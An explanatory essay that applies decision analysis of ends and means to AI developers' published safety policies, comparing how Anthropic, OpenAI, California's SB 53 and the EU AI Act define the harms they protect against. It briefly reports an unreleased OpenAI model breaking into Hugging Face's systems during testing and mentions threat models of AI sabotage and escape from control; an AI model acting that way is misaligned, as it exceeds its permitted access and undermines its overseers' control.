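# Specifying the objectives that an AI developer's safety policy should serve

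## What is the objective of a safety policy, and what is only a means to it?

An AI developer's safety policy is a published document that sets out how the company will assess its models for serious risks and limit the risks it finds. It is also called a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety policy, and four more later made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

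The purpose of a safety policy is a question for decision analysis, the study of how people can choose well when they have several aims and uncertain outcomes. Decision analysts have careful methods for stating and weighing aims, but hardly anyone has tried them on AI developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the suitability of the standard decision-support techniques for frontier AI "largely untested". Most of the method therefore has to come from work on pipelines, pollution standards and moral philosophy, and whether it suits AI developers is a matter of argument.

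### What a policy contains

The developer writes the policy and can rewrite it. Such policies were voluntary for the first two years, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. The framework must include the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk.

Most policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or make some further decision. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the "High" level, and while it is still developing a model at the "Critical" level. Each threshold is based on a threat model, meaning a plausible route from the model's abilities to a catastrophe. The three most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks,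 and AI systems that speed up AI research.

METR found nine elements that recur in the twelve policies. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, and all twelve had measures to keep users from misusing a deployed model. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The other elements concern the theft of models, how thorough tests are and when they are run, oversight, and how the company will revise the policy. Together, the elements govern whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards, how closely to guard it, and whether to keep building it.

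That list covers only what a developer does, not what the developer hopes to achieve by doing it. Statements of purpose do appear in the policies, often as a phrase like "severe harm", but such phrases leave much unspecified.

### Ends, means and stolen weights

An objective is something a decision-maker wants to achieve, stated with a direction, such as fewer deaths or lower costs. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for petroleum engineers, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguishes *fundamental objectives*, which matter in themselves, from *means objectives*, which matter only because they help to achieve fundamental ones.

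Suppose someone takes up running to stay healthy. Running more often is a means objective, and good health is the fundamental one, at least for this decision. If the runner's knees give out, swimming can replace running because it also serves good health, which has no substitute.

Keeney gives the example of an oil pipeline. Following the authorised safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents. Having fewer accidents is still only a means to less loss of life and less environmental damage, which are the final objectives.

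Safety policies contain a similar chain of means and ends. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make it work. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards. METR found measures against the theft of weights in eleven of the twelve policies (Naver's is the exception). Tighter controls on the developer's servers make theft harder, so fewer hostile groups hold a copy that the developer cannot switch off. Fewer people then get a model's help in making a pathogen or disabling a hospital's network, and fewer people die. Preventing those deaths is the only step in the chain that anyone would want for its own sake.

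Securing a model's weights against theft is a means to the objective of fewer deaths from misuse. If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, there is nothing left to steal, but the objective remains, and the developer has to pursue it some other way, perhaps by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Even a model whose weights are perfectly guarded can help a poisoner through the developer's own product. Weight security also serves ends besides safety, since stolen weights cost the developer money. A developer that cares about revenue and one that cares about lives will therefore both invest in security, but they will stop at different points, and they will disagree about how well to protect a small, unprofitable model that is unusually capable in virology.

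Keeney concludes from this distinction that options should be scored only on fundamental objectives, because scoring them on means as well counts the same benefit twice. Suppose a developer can afford either better security for the model's weights or a better filter on its outputs, and its analysts expect each to prevent the same number of deaths. If the scoresheet has one line for "deaths prevented" and another for "weights secured", the security measure gets credit on both lines and ranks higher, even though it is expected to prevent no more deaths than the filter.

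The distinction is much older than decision analysis. Philosophers separate what is good in itself (intrinsic or final value) from what is good for something else (instrumental value). Money buys a microwave, the microwave heats a meal, and the meal brings some pleasure. Each link in this chain is valuable because of what it leads to, so the chain has to end in something good in itself. Philosophers have long disagreed about what that can be. Hedonists accept only pleasure, while others would add knowledge, virtue, beauty or health. Something can also have both kinds of value, as health plausibly does. One argument in this literature, which anticipates Keeney's rule, is that adding a link to the chain doesn't change the total value if the chain still ends in the same thing. Some philosophers conclude that instrumental value is not, strictly speaking, a kind of value.

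Decision analysts keep the distinction but mostly stay out of the dispute, because they need to know only what matters for its own sake *within the decision at hand*. Whether an objective is "fundamental" therefore depends on how the decision is framed. An end in one frame can be a means in another, according to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*. A frame is the set of options open to the decision-maker together with the objectives that drive the choice. The head of security at an AI company can reasonably treat preventing theft of the weights as an end in itself, but the people who write the company's safety policy can't, because they also choose among filters, delays and cancelled projects and need an objective they can use to compare all of these options.

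### Two definitions of risk

Other industries have been managing risk for much longer, and their standards show why the objective has to come first. *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whether good or bad. It defines a "consequence" as the outcome of an event affecting objectives. Neither definition can be applied until somebody names the objectives, and ISO leaves that to the organisation. ISO's 2009 vocabulary, which InterPARES Trust quotes, gives financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples, without ranking them.

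Whether a three-month delay to a model's release counts as a risk depends on the developer's objective. If the objective is revenue, a possible delay is a risk to reduce. If it is fewer deaths from misuse, the delay may be neutral or even welcome. If it is fewer deaths from any cause, the delay looks bad again when the model would have sped up work on a vaccine. All three readings fit ISO 31000's definition of risk, so a company could follow the standard fully to protect its share price. A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is at the committee-draft stage, so the wording may change.

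Product safety standards define risk more narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, advises people who draft such standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, the objective is already set as preventing harm, and a lost sale does not count as a risk.

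ISO/IEC also advise drafters to replace the word "safe", where possible, with an indication of the objective, because the public tends to hear "safe" as a promise of protection from every hazard. "Safety helmet" becomes "protective helmet", and "safe floor-covering" becomes "slip resistant floor-covering". The advice applies to frontier safety frameworks too, since it is fair to ask whom a framework protects and from what.

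Ziosi and colleagues take the order of steps from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because they consider protecting human life and physical integrity the primary objective in a field like frontier AI. This seems right for a safety policy, but Guide 51 doesn't say how to weigh a damaged river against an injured worker. Its definition of harm is also physical, or nearly so. Swinging an election with mass-produced lies damages neither health nor property, yet Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale. A developer who copied the Guide 51 definition word for word would have trouble justifying the inclusion of either.

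### Why setting objectives is still an open problem

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on frontier AI stage by stage, from planning to mitigation, and listed the unsettled questions. These include how to specify a coherent and usable set of objectives, and when to set and revise them. They attribute both problems to a mismatch between frontier AI and established risk management.

Specifying a safety policy's objectives is difficult partly because there are many possible objectives and they can conflict. Some organisations mainly want to comply with the law, while others have social or economic goals. Each objective brings its own priorities and measure of success, and some are legally binding while others are aspirations. A general-purpose model adds to the difficulty because it has no single use that would indicate its purpose, and because a breakthrough made with it could change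 what the organisation is trying to do.

It is also unclear when a developer knows enough to set objectives for a model whose abilities keep changing. Existing frameworks place objectives at the start of the process and then recommend constant revision. What the developer later learns about the risks will affect what its objectives should have been, so they can't simply be a fixed input.

Much of what changes in a safety policy is means rather than ends, which makes frequent revision somewhat less worrying. METR's *Published company policies* shows Anthropic's policy going through nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them later than the one METR used for its count of common elements. New model abilities are a good reason to move a threshold or redesign a test, but rarely a reason to drop the objective of preventing deaths. Keeney expects an organisation's strategic values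 to "remain quite stable over time". If a developer stated its fundamental objectives separately from its thresholds, outsiders could at least tell whether a new version had changed those objectives or only the means.

A developer may still discover late that its models affect people it had never considered, or that two of its objectives conflict in a way no one foresaw. It then has to revise the objectives themselves. Ziosi and colleagues offer no procedure for this, as their stated aim is to write an agenda, but they think that settling some first principles early would keep organisations from handling each surprise ad hoc.

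For both questions, they name developers' safety and policy teams as the people who should do the work, with help from researchers in management science and organisational governance. They include affected members of the public only at the next step, deciding how much risk to accept. This order is odd, because people would get a say in how much of a danger is tolerable only after somebody else had decided which dangers count. Elsewhere, they do ask how developers might involve affected people in planning.

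### Protection, model values and acceptable risk

The question "What should this developer value?" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The objective of a safety policy can mean what the policy should protect, that is, whose lives or interests the company should serve when it decides whether to release, delay, guard or stop an AI system.

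The objective can also mean the values the model should have. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) ask which principles or values people should encode in AI systems, and who has the right to decide when people disagree about what is good. They think it makes sense to ask whether an AI system could have a lasting disposition to be compassionate across many circumstances, though it would make little sense to ask this of a car. In practice, developers answer the question of values by writing detailed specifications of how a model should behave, which guide the staff who train and correct it.

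Preventing harm is a different goal from giving a model good values. Thieves can retrain a model that has good values to do harm, and a developer could prevent every death from misuse of its models by releasing none, without learning anything about what a good model is like. The two goals overlap because a model with bad values is itself a hazard. Google DeepMind, for example, has thresholds for misalignment, the case where a model's aims depart from those of the people in charge of it. Training good values into a model is therefore one of several means to a safety policy's objective, though it may be the whole job of the people who write the model's specification.

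A separate question is how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues discuss it in its own section and cite figures from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The units differ, so the two industries can't be ranked by these numbers alone. Both regulators want fewer deaths, and the thresholds specify how far each requires risk to be reduced before it lets a plane fly or a reactor run.

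Frontier AI developers mostly have no such numbers. They use capability thresholds, which, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, substitute a model's abilities for the likelihood and severity of harm. Keeney describes a similar substitution in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. People who drew up air pollution standards usually worked in parts per million of pollutants, when questioning the people concerned would have shown that they cared about health, visibility and jobs. A limit in parts per million doesn't reveal the judgements behind it about what clean air is for and how much illness to accept, and a capability threshold has the same defect. Two developers may set the same threshold for help with biological weapons, one because it would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the other because it is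 mostly worried about being sued, and a reader could not tell from the threshold which developer had which reason.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which combines two of these questions. A developer that states its objective as safety in this sense has not said what it is protecting or how much risk it will allow. The guide ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society", which a company cannot find out by consulting only its own staff.

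## What do published safety policies say they protect?

Anthropic and OpenAI each describe in a footnote the harm that their safety policy should prevent, but the descriptions differ greatly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no general figure of this kind. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and declines to adopt any statute's definition.

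Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025, and the company is replacing it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the rewrite had begun after a new model, Astra, came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds in *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later.

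One of Anthropic's thresholds does specify a scale of harm. It covers models that could help a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. An attack that killed 5,000 people would fall far short of that, though OpenAI would count it as severe harm. For known weapons, which a person with an undergraduate science degree might make with a model's help, Anthropic requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and doesn't make clear whether 5,000 deaths would be enough.

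Anthropic's other thresholds involve different kinds of harm. One covers AI systems that could sabotage the work they are trusted with, in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The harm here is the higher probability of catastrophe, even if nobody has died yet. Another covers the automation of research, which Anthropic worries could endanger international security and suddenly shift the balance of power between countries. The policy doesn't contain a way to compare these harms, which someone would need when deciding whether to spend the next million dollars guarding against a new pathogen or against sabotage.

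OpenAI's footnote makes comparison easier because deaths and dollars can be counted. But dollars measure damage at market prices, so a blackout in Frankfurt would reach the threshold sooner than one that caused equal suffering in Lagos. Otherwise, neither company limits whose harm counts. Their definitions treat people who have never used a chatbot the same as paying customers, and Anthropic's mention of existential threats plausibly covers people who are not yet born.

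### Do the benefits count?

Anthropic presents its policy as serving a much broader objective than preventing catastrophes. The introduction describes the policy as part of how the company tries to ensure, "from the perspective of the world at large", that the benefits of its models exceed their costs. To this end, the policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes that the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

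Anthropic doesn't require these reports to state benefits in a particular unit or to show who receives them. On the website where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes for faster scientific discovery, better healthcare and better education. But to weigh these benefits against the chance of a pandemic, a reader would want to know how many years of healthy life Anthropic expects a model to add, and how sure it is. The test's wording, "the world at large", also allows benefits to some people to outweigh harms to others. For example, a model that saved 10,000 hospital patients but helped to kill 1,000 bystanders would pass.

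Anthropic may sometimes justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If the risk across the industry is high, it must also describe the benefits of continuing, including those for its mission and for its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board, must approve the report. The extra approval is a real check, but benefits of this kind still deserve more suspicion than others. Staying in business in order to do safety research is a means objective, and any developer could cite it to justify releasing almost anything. Its weight should depend on how many deaths the research can be expected to prevent.

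OpenAI's framework opens with the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and introduces each dangerous ability with a good use, such as finding cures. But when the company's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are adequate, it considers the model's capabilities, the resulting risks, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose, and the framework does not list benefits among these factors. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

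On paper, OpenAI's test is a constraint. The company must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it may pursue the benefits. Anthropic's test compares risks with benefits, so the two tests can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model would greatly speed up vaccine research but, even with every safeguard, still carried a small chance of helping a terrorist. The vaccines could justify the extra risk under a comparison, but not under a strict constraint. It's unclear how strict OpenAI's constraint is, though, because "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, and a group excited about the vaccines might find a given risk sufficiently small.

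Both companies' policies also take competitors' actions into account. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI publicly admits the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic has gone further and no longer promises to meet its full recommendations on its own. It now argues that the risk from all developers together is what matters to society. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy described the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place.

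If the objective is fewer deaths, it makes sense to look at the total, because people killed in an attack are no better off if it was planned with a rival's model. But a developer's estimate of what would have happened without it is hard to check. A company can count its own safeguard failures, but estimating its effect on the whole industry requires guesses about competitors, who have strong reasons to keep their plans secret.

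### The harms that legislators chose

GovAI says such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. However, the thresholds at which duties begin under California's law are much lower than OpenAI's.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

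An attack that killed 300 people would therefore count as a catastrophe under California law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's policy. The companies address such differences in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, while stating that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic likewise handles statutory definitions in compliance documents outside its policy. Readers who want to know what either company protects have to read at least two documents with different thresholds.

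Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" at two scales. In June 2026, a month before the current version of its policy, it published proposals for what governments should require of developers. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, as a risk of "significant death, injury, or damage". A company might reasonably want the law to apply to smaller disasters than the ones its own policy concentrates on. But a statement from Anthropic that a model poses little "catastrophic risk" could mean that the model is unlikely to kill 51 people or that it is unlikely to destabilise the world, which are very different assurances.

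The proposal covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and the automation of research. Anthropic chose these because it thinks the potential harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The first three are ways for people to get hurt. Faster research does not hurt people by itself, but Anthropic includes its automation because it could accelerate or amplify the other risks. In decision analysis, slowing or guarding automated research is therefore a means objective.

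Under the proposal, developers would also have to report certain incidents to the government within 15 days, and the threshold for reporting is far lower. An incident would qualify if a model escaped control and injured one person, or if someone stole a model's weights and nobody was injured. A low threshold is sensible for reports because a regulator who heard only about catastrophes would learn of problems too late.

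The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by its reach and by its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no casualty threshold. Neither OpenAI's definition of severe harm nor Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes fundamental rights. This breadth makes the Act's definition vague, because it doesn't specify how many people must lose how much of their privacy before a risk becomes systemic. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

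| Text | Harm | Size | Whose harm | Place of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems | No general figure; COVID-19 as the scale for new weapons | The world at large | Each Risk Report must weigh them against the risks |
| OpenAI's policy, version 2 | Death, grave injury, economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Anyone | Part of the mission; not among the advisory group's listed grounds for judging safeguards |
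| Anthropic's proposal for law | Death, injury, damage | In line with SB 53 | Anyone | No part in the definition |
| California's SB 53 | Death, serious injury, property damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Anyone | No part in the definition |
| EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | No casualty figure | People and society in the EU | No part in the definition |

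A definition that sets its threshold in deaths or dollars suggests how its drafters would trade one for the other. California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion works out to $20 million a person. If OpenAI's footnote is read as, say, 2,000 people or $200 billion, the figure is $100 million. Neither California nor OpenAI has claimed to value a life at these amounts, and a threshold only marks where concern begins. But anyone using the definitions to rank a likely blackout against an unlikely poisoning would need an exchange rate, and these two differ by a factor of five.

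Complying with the law also doesn't guarantee that people are safe. METR, which counted the common elements of the published policies, has written a model framework for developers to adapt, based mainly on the EU code. METR (2025) warns that it does not believe the result "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### What the tests measure

None of these harms has happened on the scale the companies describe, so the companies cannot count them to see whether the number is falling, and they measure models instead.

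In OpenAI's approach to biological weapons, several steps separate a test result from a death. The company first runs automated tests, whose measurements it calls "proxies" for whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Experts wrote the questions, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include topics such as what to do when a laboratory process goes wrong. If the scores are high enough, the company may order slower studies, such as ones with people working in a real laboratory. The advisory group then decides whether the model has reached the "High" threshold, which means it would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Finally, a threat model links this ability to more frequent terrorist attacks.

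A test score is therefore a proxy measure for an ability, and the ability is itself a proxy measure for harm. What gets lost at the second step is easiest to see with some arithmetic. Roughly, the number of people who die in such attacks each year depends on three things:

*expected deaths = people who try × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success*

In a hypothetical example, 200 people a year try to make a pathogen, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds without help from AI, and each success kills 5,000 people. That makes 100 expected deaths a year. A developer then releases a model that raises the chance of success to one in 1,000 for anyone who uses it. If all 200 people can use it, expected deaths rise to 1,000 a year. If the developer's safeguards keep 190 of them from getting any help, expected deaths rise only to 145. The safeguards reduce the increase in expected deaths from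 900 to 45, even though the model and its score on any test of ability are the same in both cases.

A capability threshold mainly concerns the middle term of the product. It leaves out how many people want to do harm, how many of them can reach the model, whether a vaccine or a software patch would limit the damage, and what benefits the model brings. If the same model sped up medical research enough to prevent 60 deaths a year, the guarded release would prevent more deaths than it caused, but the unguarded one would still be a disaster. Anthropic's aim of making benefits exceed costs depends on this difference, which a capability threshold can't measure.

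Because OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline, a model could also cross the threshold while adding almost nothing to the danger, if it only matched ten others already free to download. The company corrects for this later, when its advisory group considers the risk from other developers' models. OpenAI uses the threshold to decide when to start thinking about safeguards, and makes the harder judgement about the risk to people afterwards.

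Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even further from any injury. Models can cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic takes this to mean a doubling of the rate that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to lead to more. Doubling fits two years' progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by nine, a year at the doubled rate multiplies them by 81.

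In July 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace flat. It decided that it would not, because the trend might well stay flat, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both positions are reasonable, but the argument was about the pace of progress, which is only indirectly linked to the conflicts between states that Anthropic fears. The decision did not address whether research at that pace would make such a conflict more likely.

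Three of the four revisions that Anthropic made between April and July changed or clarified a threshold. In 2024, it had also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that these abilities didn't call for stronger safeguards. Even a settled threshold can be hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

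There is a good case for using such measures anyway. A developer can test a model's abilities before releasing it, when there is still time to act, rather than waiting to count deaths afterwards. A public threshold is also harder to argue away the week before a launch than a general promise to keep people safe.

Aviation and nuclear power have numerical limits on the risk of a crash or a death. Engineers in both industries also use proxies, such as the strength of a bolt or the failure rate of a pump, but they have to show how these parts together keep the risk below the limit. An AI developer that has a capability threshold without a limit on harm can show that a model has exceeded the threshold, but it has no agreed point at which its safeguards are sufficient.

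OpenAI has moved some way towards the older practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any of the most advanced training runs. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how risky something is. The company calls this an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings surprises. A safety case would also be useful because its writers have to begin by stating what must not happen, and to whom, which developers can leave out when they use thresholds.

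OpenAI's classification of Astra shows how the thresholds work in the meantime. OpenAI placed the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This describes a frightening ability clearly, but estimating the harm would also require knowing how many hospitals and power stations run such systems, how fast their owners can repair them, and whether Astra will find more flaws for the people repairing these systems than for attackers.

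A more recent proposal relies on a less direct proxy. In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and described it as the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ. A single number would make it easier for companies to compare themselves with one another, but perplexity doesn't show whether a model has become good at virology or at tax law, and those two models would probably need different safeguards.

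### Harms that stay off the list

OpenAI is unusually open about how it decides which risks to track. It sets thresholds and required safeguards for an ability only if the ability creates a risk that meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to the harm, the harm must be severe, and the company must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these conditions.

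Because of the condition on measurement, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier, where it studies risks but sets no thresholds for them, although a single nuclear weapon could kill far more people than its definition of severe harm requires. It said that much of the knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the danger by itself, and that fissile material is hard to get. Only the second reason suggests that the risk is small, and a policy that drops dangers because nobody can measure them will look safer than it is.

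Requiring that harm be immediate or irreversible excludes damage that builds up. If a model helped fraudsters take $20,000 each from 100,000 pensioners over three years, the pensioners might well regard it as a catastrophe. The $2 billion total is twice the figure in California's SB 53, but that law counts only single incidents. OpenAI's threshold is a hundred times higher, so the loss would fall short of it even if it were sudden.

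Persuasion was the most public omission. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI says that many problems with persuasive AI need society-wide solutions and don't fit its definition of severe harm. It still bans the use of its products for political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. Google DeepMind's policy and the EU code both include manipulation, so the same ability can require a formal risk assessment under one document but not under another.

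OpenAI sets its threshold for harm in deaths and dollars, so the policy could miss a campaign of lies that changed the result of an election. Such a campaign might kill nobody and destroy nothing, however many people it deceived. Lowering the threshold from thousands of deaths to fifty would not change this. To cover elections, OpenAI would have to add something like self-government to the list of things it wants to protect.

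Both companies defend a narrow scope as a way to stay focused. OpenAI sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and says its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society address other risks. This argument has some merit, because safety teams are small and each threshold would probably get less care in a policy with forty than in one with four.

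When a developer moves a harm from its safety policy to another document, protection against that harm usually weakens. If a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. Its rules against political manipulation apply mostly after release, and they mainly let the company refuse requests and ban accounts. So a developer can truthfully say that it deals with a harm elsewhere, even though that harm can no longer stop a release. A developer could avoid this problem and still keep its policy short by listing every harm that might justify a delay, while reserving the expensive tests for the worst few.

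During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI then strengthened its monitoring, introduced safeguards earlier in development and paused some training for two weeks. The company said the breach was only part of the reason. The incident fell far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, since nobody died and the damage was nowhere near hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may have treated the break-in as a warning of something much worse, which would fit its policy. It may also care about not breaking into other people's computers, in which case its definition of severe harm describes only part of what it is trying to prevent.

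### Policies and larger purposes

Anthropic and OpenAI are legally committed to more than avoiding disasters because both are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law lets the directors decide how to balance these interests, and only shareholders can sue over their decisions. People harmed by a model therefore cannot enforce the directors' duty to consider them.

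"The long-term benefit of humanity" is too broad to guide a decision about a release date, and a safety policy would be the natural place to make part of it precise. OpenAI's recent statements show how much can be lost in doing so. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control of the future. People Matters reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October the company reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

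Some of the difference is harmless. Honesty is a good quality in a model, but a developer can leave it to the people who write the model's specification. Leaving out control over the future is more serious, because a release could take that control away from people. If AI systems gradually took over the important decisions of governments and companies while everybody stayed healthy and grew richer, no severe harm would have occurred under the definition in the Preparedness Framework's footnote. Yet OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement in the same framework partly because of the risk to human control. Its staff are evidently trying to protect something that the definition leaves out, and they could add it in the rewrite.

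## How can an end be told apart from a means?

Before OpenAI can add human control over the future to its definition of severe harm, its staff need to know whether they value control in itself or only because AI systems outside human control might kill people. According to a summary of Keeney's book, he tells ends from means by asking of each objective, "Why is this objective important?" If the answer is another objective, the first one is a means, and he asks the same question about the second. If the answer is that the objective simply matters, it may be an end.

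*Identifying, prioritizing, and using multiple objectives* (Keeney, 2013) gives the example of a country preparing for floods. Clear communication matters because people then evacuate in time, and a timely evacuation matters because fewer people drown. If you ask why that matters, the answer will probably be that saving lives is the reason for having a flood plan at all, and the questioning can stop there.

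An objective can also matter because it is part of a broader one. A road safety planner may say that preventing the deaths of children matters because preventing deaths matters, but fewer child deaths are part of fewer deaths, not a means to them. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly that help distinguish the two relations. "Why is that important?" leads from a means towards an end, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back again. "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part to the whole, and "What do you mean by that?" leads from the whole to its parts. The planner can score child deaths and adult deaths separately and add the scores, as long as total deaths aren't scored too. But adding a score for evacuations to a score for deaths counts the same people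 twice, because evacuations are a means of preventing deaths.

Here is how the sorting might go for an invented list of objectives at an AI developer:

| Proposed objective | Why is it important? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add more safeguards | Fewer people get a model's help with an attack | Means |
| Test models earlier in training | Safeguards can be ready before release | Means |
| Keep up with competitors | The company keeps its revenue and its influence on the industry | Means |
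| Speed up medical research | Fewer people die of disease | Means |
| Prevent deaths from misuse | It is a reason for having the policy | End |
| Publish test results | Outsiders can catch mistakes, and people should know what endangers them | Means, and perhaps also an end |
| Consult outside biologists | The company will judge the risks better | Part of a different decision |

The last row shows a kind of item that Keeney removes. In the flood example, somebody might propose involving the people who live near the river. This is a good idea, but it concerns who should take part in the planning and doesn't help to compare one flood plan with another.

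Drawing an arrow for each answer turns the list into a means-ends network. The arrows can branch because one means may serve several ends. Keeping emergency supplies in stock, for instance, protects both property and lives. In a developer's network, a filter that blocks questions about viruses would have arrows to both fewer deaths from misuse and slower vaccine research. A plain list of safety measures would not show the second effect. The network should contain only means the decision-maker can realistically control, so the developer would leave out the number of people who want to start an epidemic, even though the number of deaths depends on it.

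### Where to stop asking

One could keep asking why each objective matters until every answer was the good of humanity, so one has to choose where to stop. The summary of Keeney's book illustrates this choice with carbon monoxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency could try to reduce emissions, the concentration in the air, people's exposure, or the resulting illness. Each of these objectives is broader than the one before and calls for a wider set of options. An agency that aims only to reduce emissions will regulate engines, while one that aims to reduce exposure might also move a bus station away from a school.

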